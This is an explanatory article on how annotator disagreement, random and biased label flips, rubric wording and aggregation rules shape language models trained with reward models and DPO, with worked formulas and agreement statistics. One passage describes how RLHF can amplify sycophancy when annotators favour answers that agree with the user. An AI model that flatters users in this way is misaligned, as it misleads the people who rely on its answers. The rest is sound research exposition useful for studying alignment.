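# How Sensitive Aligned Language Models Are to Annotator Disagreement, Label Noise and Rubric Wording

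## How labels shape a model, and what sensitivity to them means

A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Developers then train it to answer questions usefully and decline to help with harm. Much of this second phase, known as post-training, relies on judgments about which of two answers is better. People make some of these judgments, and other language models make the rest using written criteria. The judgments serve as labels, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones and less likely to produce answers like the rejected ones.

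The people who judge are annotators, usually contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 of them to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly those annotators and the researchers themselves, rather than to human values in general. How different would the model have been if other people had judged, some labels had been wrong, or the written criteria had been worded differently?

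### From the annotator's screen to the trained model

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers and labels for which answer is better. In one pair, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects physical discipline, and the other offers some methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate how annotators disagree about safety.

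Four annotators compare each pair of answers in MultiPref. Each annotator picks an answer or declares a tie, and marks any preference as slight or significant. InstructGPT collected more from its annotators, who scored each answer's quality from 1 to 7, answered yes/no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment, and then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt.

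The instructions given to annotators may also decide the label for the pet question. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. The first rule gives an annotator a reason to choose the list of methods, while the second gives a reason to choose the refusal. The same person could therefore label the same pair differently under the two rules, even if their views on pets stayed the same.

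Suppose three annotators prefer the refusal and one prefers the list. An aggregation rule turns their four labels into training data. Majority vote records a single win for the refusal and discards the dissent. Keeping all the labels enters the pair four times, with three wins for the refusal and one for the list. When annotators score each answer separately, as in the HelpSteer2 dataset with its 1-to-5 scale, developers can also average the scores. To save money, InstructGPT's developers had a single annotator label most comparisons, so they mostly had no labels to combine.

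The labels then usually train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. If all four labels on the pet pair stay in the data, the best fit to that pair alone is 75%, a gap of about 1.1. With the majority label alone, the best fit is 100%, which no finite gap reaches, so training keeps widening the gap until other pairs or the end of the run stop it. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways. Keeping all labels lowered the average predicted preference on agreed MultiPref pairs from 0.79 to 0.67, but both kinds of reward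 model favoured one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones.

Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards what scores well. The starting point is normally a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Unchecked optimisation would drag the model into regions where the reward model's scores mean little, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the start. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

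$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, $x$ a prompt, $y$ an answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far apart the two models' answer probabilities lie. A larger beta holds the model closer to its start, and so limits how far any set of labels, sound or faulty, can move it. InstructGPT used 0.02, though a value of beta means little without the scale of the rewards it competes with.

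Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that paper introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. Training makes the refusal more likely and the list less likely, relative to the starting model. How the trained model will respond to a question about shock collars or smacking a child depends on how it generalises, which no label on the pet pair determines.

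The annotator can also be a machine. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and fine-tuned on the revisions. They then gave a model a prompt, two answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question, and used its choices as the harmlessness labels for a reward model. People still provided the helpfulness labels. A model that compares or scores answers in this way is an LLM judge. The written criteria are its rubric, or a constitution when they form a document of general principles. Bai and colleagues used roughly ten principles, which they chose in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way. Changing one principle can reverse the label on every pair it applies to, whereas a careless annotator's mistakes affect one label at a time.

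### Choices that could have gone otherwise

Developers choose most parts of this pipeline. When hiring annotators for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues favoured candidates who agreed with them, setting soft cutoffs of 75% agreement both on flagging sensitive speech and on comparing answers. Of the 19 annotators who later answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. The researchers also kept changing the instructions during the project, and they called for more study of how instructions and interface design affect the labels and, through them, the model.

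Labels can also depend on whether annotators choose between answers or rate them. Psychologists have long known that people may choose A over B yet give B the higher score. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, add that side-by-side comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers.

Filtering is easy to overlook because the finished dataset doesn't show what was removed. InstructGPT's developers dropped ties. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Filters can also remove annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) found that excluding the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

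### Three things that go by the name of noise

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) call a label noisy when it differs from a ground truth such as an expert's choice. They say 20 to 40% of the pairs used in training have noisy labels. Their definition suits their experiments, but it covers at least three different things.

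Some labels are slips, where the annotator misread the answer, misunderstood the task or clicked the wrong button. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one annotator twice scored a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt, giving it 1 out of 100 the first time and 47 the second, presumably without reading it properly the second time. Clearer guidelines and better screens reduce slips.

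Other labels differ because annotators really disagree. One person considers a light smack on a dog's nose ordinary training and another considers it cruelty. A guideline may get them to choose the same label, but it won't change what they believe. Xu and colleagues call such legitimate disagreement human label variation. It is common, but much of it has little to do with morals. Zhang and colleagues traced over 75% of the disagreements in two datasets to matters such as length, complexity and prompts open to several readings.

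The third group consists of answers given without a settled opinion. Asked to rate a chatbot's reply to "Hello", one annotator gave it 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. Judgments that people form on the spot are more awkward. Another annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps finding it balanced one day and evasive the next. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as two categories, since judgments formed on the spot still carry some information about what the person cares about. In both cases, though, a developer who repeated the labelling might get different data.

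Asking the same annotator again helps to separate the three. A slip tends to disappear on a careful second look, a real difference persists, and an unsettled answer changes from one time to the next. The test misses annotators who each read "helpful" in their own way, one as informative and another as comforting, and apply that reading consistently.

A label is noisy if it differs from the one the same annotator would give after careful thought, or from the one a stated standard requires. Disagreement is broader and means only that different annotators gave different labels. The distinction matters for training because collecting more labels per pair averages out random mistakes, but when annotators' values differ, it only gives a more precise estimate of what the majority of that particular pool thinks.

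### Sensitivity as a comparison of training runs

A model's sensitivity to a labelling choice, such as the annotator pool or the aggregation rule, is how much some measured behaviour changes between two training runs that differ only in that choice. This change has to be compared with seed variation, which is the spread across runs that use the same data and settings but different random seeds. The seed determines the order of the examples and the initial values of any newly added weights, so changing it gives a somewhat different model.

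*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean example of labels shaping a model. The researchers took survey questions on which the majority answers of US Democrats and Republicans differ, and built training sets in which a chosen share of the examples carried the Democratic answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, on an even mixture and then applied DPO with various mixtures. Their agreement score is the number of the model's answers that match the Democratic majority, divided by the number that match either party's majority. The score was 0.24 with 40% Democratic labels in the DPO stage and 0.75 with 60%. The standard deviation over three seeds averaged 0.023. The gap of 0.51 is 22 times that figure, or about 16 times after accounting for seed variation in both runs.

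Changing a fifth of the labels reversed the model's apparent politics, but the experiment has two limitations. All the labels concerned contested opinions, whereas ordinary preference data is mostly about other things. (In a separate test with supervised fine-tuning, the effect persisted when the training data included five general-knowledge examples for every opinion example.) More seriously, when Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the relation between training mixture and score usually reversed too. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers.

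Seed variation is sometimes larger. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, scored from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which used a 35-billion-parameter model, accuracy varied more across three runs that differed only in seed than it did with any change of data or recipe the researchers tried. All three runs still produced reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended, so a seed can affect one behaviour without affecting another. Averaging over several seeds helps. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), cognitive-bias scores varied moderately across three seeds, but the averages recovered the original models' pattern.

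Reward models can differ even when they are trained on the same labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models differing only in their random seeds performed alike on familiar data but diverged on new data. When the pretraining seeds differed, two reward models chose different best answers from sixteen candidates more than half the time, and the language model took on the preferences of the reward model used to train it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models trained on the same preference data gave the same answers substantially different scores, and that constant offsets could not explain the differences. A developer who changes the annotators, retrains once and sees a change therefore has little evidence that the annotators caused it.

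### What "values" means in a measurement

Researchers cannot observe a model's values directly, so they measure its behaviour. Opinion surveys are the easiest method to run, but the trouble with option order suggests that they are fragile. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead asked each model 550 open questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, collected five answers per question, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with the classification 92% of the time. Refusal rates measure how often a model declines a request like the one about the pet. Toxicity scores, usually from an automatic classifier, measure abusive language but not which side a polite answer takes.

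The most common measure is the win rate, which Gao and colleagues define as the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scores higher than the starting model's, according to a reward model that they treat as the truth. A win rate can stay the same while a model's values change. If 20 of 1,000 test prompts touch on a contested question, a model that changes sides on all 20 shifts its win rate by at most two percentage points, and even that shift may cancel out, because the reward model will score some of the new positions higher and others lower. Capability benchmarks are even less sensitive to such changes. Liu and colleagues produced models whose Democratic agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and found no systematic relation between the opinion mixture and performance on eight standard tests.

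Bhatia and colleagues examined two widely used preference datasets and found that the winning and losing answers differed mostly in style and seldom in stance. They concluded that training on those pairs changed the models' stances little compared with supervised fine-tuning, which had already set most of them, although one method did raise support on climate questions by 0.27. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO raised the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 0.53. Flipping labels in an ordinary dataset will therefore mostly disrupt a model's preferences about style. If its values don't change, that may be because the labels contained little information about values.

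### Which evidence bears on the question

The most direct evidence comes from training the same model on different people's judgments and comparing the results on value-laden prompts. Experiments that reword the instructions or the rubric come close if researchers then train a model on the new labels; otherwise, they have to guess the effect on the model. Deliberately corrupting labels gives researchers good control over the flip rate, the share of labels reversed, and is practical to repeat. Gao and colleagues ran five to ten seeds per setting. But random flips resemble mistakes far more than they resemble different convictions, and the outcome measured is usually a win rate. Resampling redraws labels from the same source, so it isolates chance variation between draws but cannot show what another pool of annotators would have preferred.

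Agreement studies involve no training, but they show how much the labels might have differed, which is a precondition for sensitivity. Theoretical work derives exactly what a given pattern of labels should do to a model, provided assumptions such as Bradley-Terry hold. Deployed models are the ones people use, but any two differ in so many ways that attributing a difference in their values to the labels is mostly conjecture.

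## What theory predicts about noisy and divided labels

Most of the theory rests on two formulas, one for fitting scores to labels and one for training a model on the scores. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels on a pair favour answer $y_1$ over answer $y_2$, and let $u$ be the gap between their scores. The Bradley-Terry loss on that pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(u)-p$, so the best fit has $\sigma(u)=p$, or equivalently

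$$u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At the optimum, the score gap equals the log-odds of the labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the same result for DPO, where the gap comes from the language model's own probabilities.

The second formula solves the training goal, which is reward minus beta times the distance from the starting model. The best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Comparing two answers, and substituting the fitted gap, gives

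$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual values of beta between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds in the labels to between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer, beta is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the ideal model picks the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. Real training runs stop before they reach this optimum, so the numbers below are better read as the direction and strength of training's effect than as forecasts.

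### Labels flipped at random

Suppose each label has the same chance $e$ of being reversed, whatever the pair. A label favours $y_1$ either because it did so originally and survived, or because it favoured $y_2$ and flipped:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build their analysis on this model. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what the flips do to the margin:

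$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, the same answer wins by less.

In the earlier question about disciplining a pet, if 90% of careful labels would favour the refusal over the list of methods, slips that reverse a fifth of the labels would cut that share to $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74$ and the fitted score gap from 2.20 to 1.05. With beta at 0.5 and equal starting odds, the model's odds of refusing would fall from $9^2$, or 81 to 1, to $(0.74/0.26)^2$, or about 8 to 1. When choosing between these two answers, it would give the list about once in nine times instead of once in 82.

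With beta at 0.1, the same flips cut the odds from about 3.5 billion to 1 to about 35,000 to 1, a change no ordinary evaluation would detect. But for a close pair, where 55% of careful labels favour the refusal, the flips lower that share to 53% and the model's refusal rate from 88% to 77%. Random noise should therefore have a detectable effect mainly on questions that already divide annotators, including most contested moral ones.

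Noise also increases the number of labels needed to learn. Chowdhury and colleagues designed a corrected DPO loss that removes the bias from random flips on average, provided the developer knows the flip rate $e$. For a simplified model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, the bound on its error grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)$, and the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$. A flip rate of 0.2 therefore requires about 2.8 times as many labels as noise-free data, and a rate of 0.4 requires 25 times as many. This is because flips shrink the margin while the scatter in the labels stays about as large.

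This reassuring picture depends on every pair's label being equally likely to flip. Annotators presumably make more mistakes when two answers are close, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats flips concentrated on close comparisons as more realistic. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model such uncertainty by dividing the true score gap by a number $\omega$ before drawing the label. In the formula for the trained model's odds, this has the same effect as multiplying beta by $\omega$. A developer who tunes beta by looking at the finished model might cancel this kind of noise without knowing it was there.

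Flips that favour one side do more damage. Qu and colleagues allow the flip rate to differ by item and by direction:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,p + \varepsilon_1\,(1-p)$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the chance of reversing a label that should favour $y_1$, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the chance of reversing one that should favour $y_2$. Suppose careful judgment would favour the refusal 60% of the time, but hurried annotators tend to mark refusals down as unhelpful, so they reverse 40% of the labels that should favour the refusal and only 10% of those that should favour the list. Then $q = 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.40$, so most labels favour the list even though only 28% of them are wrong. If the same number of wrong labels were spread at random, 54% of labels would still favour the refusal.

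Adding annotators who share a bias won't remove it, because a systematic shift in their labels can carry over into the reward model, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes. If the shift changes the score gap between two responses by $\Delta r$, it multiplies the ideal model's odds of producing one over the other by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a shift of 0.2 multiplies those odds by more than seven.

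*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general rule. How much training changes a behaviour depends on how strongly that behaviour correlates with high reward among the starting model's own answers. Randomly flipped labels weaken this correlation. If annotators tend to favour answers that agree with the user, agreement becomes correlated with high reward, and training then amplifies the model's tendency to agree.

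### A pool with two opinions

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes but the annotators belong to two groups. Group A prefers the refusal 80% of the time and group B 30% of the time. If A supplies a share $s$ of the labels, the pooled preference is

$$p = 0.8\,s + 0.3\,(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.5\,s$$

The majority changes sides at $s=0.4$. Raising A's share from 35% to 45% moves the pooled preference from 0.475 to 0.525, which most people reading the dataset would describe as an even split both times. The trained model's behaviour depends on beta, again with equal starting odds:

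| Beta | Refusals with A at 35% | Refusals with A at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

When the labels are split almost evenly, a change of one percentage point in them moves the model by roughly $1/\beta$ points. Further from an even split, the same change has almost no effect. Raising A's share from 70% to 80% is just as large a change in hiring, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 it moves the refusal rate only from 99.8% to 99.98%. How much a change of annotators matters therefore depends heavily on how evenly the labels were split beforehand.

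The tipping point depends on the starting model. If that model gives the list 99 times for every refusal and beta is 0.1, 61% of the labels must favour the refusal before the trained model does, which requires group A to supply 63% of them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses a 99-to-1 imbalance to illustrate how training can discard minority opinions altogether. Imbalances like this are common between individual answers because the probability of a text shrinks with every added word.

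Majority voting makes the refusal rate more sensitive to who is hired, and the effect grows with the number of annotators per pair. Suppose the developer draws three annotators at random for each of many similar pairs and keeps only the majority label. If a fraction $p$ of the pool prefers one response, at least two of the three will choose it with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, so a pooled preference of 0.525 becomes 0.537. With beta at 0.1, the same change in hiring then moves refusals from 18% to 82%, instead of from 27% to 73%.

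The example is much simplified, since real annotators don't fall into two uniform groups and training usually stops early. Liu and colleagues measured a shift from 0.24 to 0.75 when the Democratic share of labels rose from 40% to 60%. That is steeper than the change in the labels but much gentler than the shift from 2% to 98% that the formula gives at a beta of 0.1.

Pooled labels also don't show how annotators differ. A pooled preference of 0.5 could come from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or from one group that finds the answers equally good. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying the hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers, so pairwise labels alone are not enough. A developer may therefore be near a tipping point and be unable to tell from the pooled labels which groups could push the model past it.

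### Preferences about pairs nobody labelled

So far each pair has stood alone, but the Bradley-Terry model also links them. Take three answers to the pet question: $i$ explains how to train the animal with rewards, $j$ lists methods of physical discipline, and $k$ is a curt refusal. Annotators compare $i$ with $j$ and $j$ with $k$, but never $i$ with $k$. Because score gaps add up,

$$\log\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} + \log\frac{p_{jk}}{1-p_{jk}}$$

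the labels on the first two pairs fix the prediction for the third. To find how much it moves, hold $p_{jk}$ constant and differentiate both sides. The derivative of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\frac{\partial p_{ik}}{\partial p_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})}{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}$$

The denominator is tiny when $p_{ij}$ is close to 0 or 1. Suppose nearly everyone dislikes the list, with $p_{ij}=0.99$ and $p_{jk}=0.01$. The two gaps cancel, so $p_{ik}$ is 0.50, and the derivative is about 25. If ten labels in a thousand change and $p_{ij}$ falls to 0.98, the odds of $i$ over $k$ become $49/99$ and $p_{ik}$ drops to about 0.33. With beta at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the model would go from choosing the helpful explanation half the time to choosing it less than once in a thousand, even though no annotator compared $i$ with $k$.

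In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) proved that this effect arises in any smooth, symmetric model where preference depends only on a score gap, and that the derivative can be arbitrarily large if preferences are strong enough. They also derived a formula for how much of the space of possible values for the two labelled preferences, here $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$, is affected. By that formula, the derivative exceeds 2 in about 7% of the space and 10 in about 0.3%. A safety dataset full of obviously bad answers could still have many pairs in these small regions, because they lie in the corners where preferences are nearly unanimous.

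To test whether trained language models behave this way, they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, 99% of the labels favoured the first animal over the second. The share favouring the second over the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. They used three seeds per dataset, and the learned preferences sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data.

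However, some of the jumps occurred where the theory predicts no special sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that these came from biases already in the model and difficulties in optimisation. The exponent $1/\beta$ may also explain them, since it can produce abrupt switches near an even split without any chain of inference.

The effects of random label flips can cancel out. In the pet example, flipping 1% of the labels on both pairs weakens the two preferences equally, so $p_{ik}$ stays at 0.50. The effects don't cancel when one preference is stronger than the other. If $p_{ij}$ is 0.999 instead, $p_{ik}$ starts at 0.91, and the same 1% flip rate lowers it to 0.65.

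The obvious remedy is to collect direct comparisons of $i$ and $k$. Xu and Kankanhalli also find smaller sensitive regions when annotators rank three or more answers at once, though these rankings cost more. Their analysis doesn't apply if people's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can represent them.

### Why the most valued answer can lose

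When annotators disagree, it is unclear what a single score represents. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when preferences depend on hidden context, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to them ranks answers by Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects the label but that the reward model never sees, such as who the annotator was or which criterion they applied. Borda count is a voting rule, and an answer's count here is the average probability that it beats another answer drawn from the set.

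The proof is short. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero. If all pairs are equally common, and leaving aside the small penalty on large scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues allow for, this gives for every answer $a$

$$\sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) = \sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c)$$

The left side is the Borda count up to a constant factor. The right side is larger for answers with higher scores, so ranking answers by Borda count and by score must give the same order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

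A Borda count can differ sharply from average utility, the average of how much each person values an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers:

| Answer | Value to annotators | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

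Answer a has more than twice the average utility of b, and 60% of annotators prefer it in a direct comparison. But b gets the higher score because it beats c more reliably. Solving the equations for this example gives a fitted model that predicts only 46% of annotators would choose a over b. With beta at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model would choose a over b about 19% of the time. If the annotators had never seen c, the trained model would have chosen a 98% of the time.

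Developers' choice of which answers to show annotators can thus reverse a preference between two other answers, even if no annotator's values change. Halpern and colleagues raise a related worry about near-duplicates, since language models produce many of them. Each extra paraphrase of an answer gives more weight to comparisons with that answer.

Borda counts favour answers that are acceptable to many over answers that some love and others hate. Whether that is a defect depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose mostly high-income users would rather not hear about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly harms the students who need the money. They also warn that giving more weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could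 be quite dangerous.

Comparisons alone don't contain enough information to recover average utility. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0. In one population, half the people value answer B at 3 and half at −1. In a second population, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Both populations produce a 50:50 split in the labels, so no algorithm given only those labels can distinguish them, even though B's average utility is +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

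Siththaranjan and colleagues find that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden variation is independent, has the same distribution for every answer, and meets a mild condition on its shape. Uniform random flips also leave the ranking unchanged, because they shrink every Borda count towards one half by the same factor. Real differences in values tend not to have the same distribution for every answer. For example, people differ much more about smacking a dog than about giving it a treat.

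*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how much average utility can be lost when users value answers between 0 and 1 and choose between them with some randomness. If users pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility when there is one comparison per user and many possible answers. The Borda rule guarantees at least about 16%. If training must also keep the model close to its starting point, the share that standard methods can guarantee shrinks exponentially as users become more decisive. These are worst cases built from carefully chosen populations. The labels can't rule them out, but they don't describe a typical training run.

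The Borda theorem assumes that the developer knows the true preference shares for all pairs, and that each answer's score can be set independently. Halpern and colleagues note that if developers take a majority vote before fitting, the ranking instead follows the Copeland rule, which orders answers by the number of pairwise contests they win. That would put answer a first in the example above. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites later results that suitably reweighting the loss can also restore agreement with pairwise majorities.

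Hidden context has visible effects in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. This is consistent with the theory, although many aggregation rules would be expected to produce some kind of compromise.

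### When the network must generalise from noisy labels

The assumption that each score can vary freely is the least realistic one in these derivations. Most pairs in InstructGPT's data had a single label, which no finite score gap fits exactly. A trained network learns moderate gaps partly because it shares parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs offset each other. In practice, $p$ is roughly the share of labels among the pairs the network treats as alike, and nobody chooses the boundaries of those groups. Sharing parameters lets the network average out labeling slips, but it also carries a bias in labels about dogs over to questions about children.

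Im and Li analyse a case with shared parameters. They represent each prompt by the direction of its embedding, the list of numbers a network computes from a text. The prompts are of two kinds, which cluster around different directions and call for opposite responses. Each cluster follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Each label flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. The analysis covers DPO and several related losses.

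Their measure of error $\mathcal{R}$ is the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks the wrong way round. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the dimension of the embeddings, and $\gamma$ a measure of how tightly the clusters concentrate. If the clusters are far enough apart, and

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then with high probability

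$$\mathcal{R} \le c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The flip rate appears only in the condition. Below the threshold, the guarantee is the same for clean and noisy labels, and more data brings the threshold closer to one half: going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples shrinks the remaining distance by a factor of about 2.7. For loosely concentrated clusters, the data needed to withstand a given flip rate grows at least in proportion to $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the same dependence on the flip rate that Chowdhury and colleagues found. At a flip rate of one half, the expected error is one half, as it must be.

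The separation between clusters depends on the model as well as the data. On statements about wanting to remove safety precautions, Im and Li measured a separation of 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The same labels, with the same errors, could therefore degrade one model's behaviour but not another's. Their noise experiments on these models follow the predicted pattern.

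A low error rate is a limited guarantee because it measures only which answer ranks first. In the earlier example, flipped labels cut the odds of refusing from 81:1 to about 8:1, but the error rate would not change. The independence assumption is also doubtful for real data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones and collect them from annotators who differ systematically.

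Im and Li suggest that their theorem still applies when flip rates vary between examples, using the average rate. That seems reasonable if there are only two clusters and flips are unrelated to content. Suppose instead that annotators reverse 60% of the labels on one recognisable topic, which makes up 5% of the data, and 10% of the labels on everything else. The average flip rate is 12.5%, well below the threshold for a large dataset. A network that can distinguish the topic would still learn the reversed preference there. This would raise its overall error rate by at most about five percentage points.

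## How often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

In theory, a model is most sensitive to its labels where annotators are almost evenly divided. Agreement studies measure how often annotators disagree with each other, and a smaller group of studies measures how often one person answers the same question differently on another day. The results depend a good deal on how researchers measure agreement.

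### Percentages, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It makes no allowance for luck, and two people who tossed a coin over every pair of answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

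Suppose two annotators sort 100 chatbot answers into acceptable and harmful:

| | Second annotator: acceptable | Second annotator: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: acceptable | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| First annotator: harmful | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 answers. Each calls 88 acceptable and 12 harmful, and they agree on 80. At those rates, chance alone would give an agreement of $0.88 \times 0.88 + 0.12 \times 0.12 = 0.789$. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore $(0.80 - 0.789)/(1 - 0.789)$, or about 0.05. The low value is appropriate because at least one annotator called 22 of the answers harmful, but both did so for only two of them. If they had instead agreed on 40 acceptable and 40 harmful answers, with the disagreements still split ten and ten, kappa would have been 0.60.

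Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. Pairwise comparisons seldom have this problem. If the two answers appear in random order, annotators choose each position about half the time, and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate, minus one. Agreement of 73% then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, and 63% to about 0.26.

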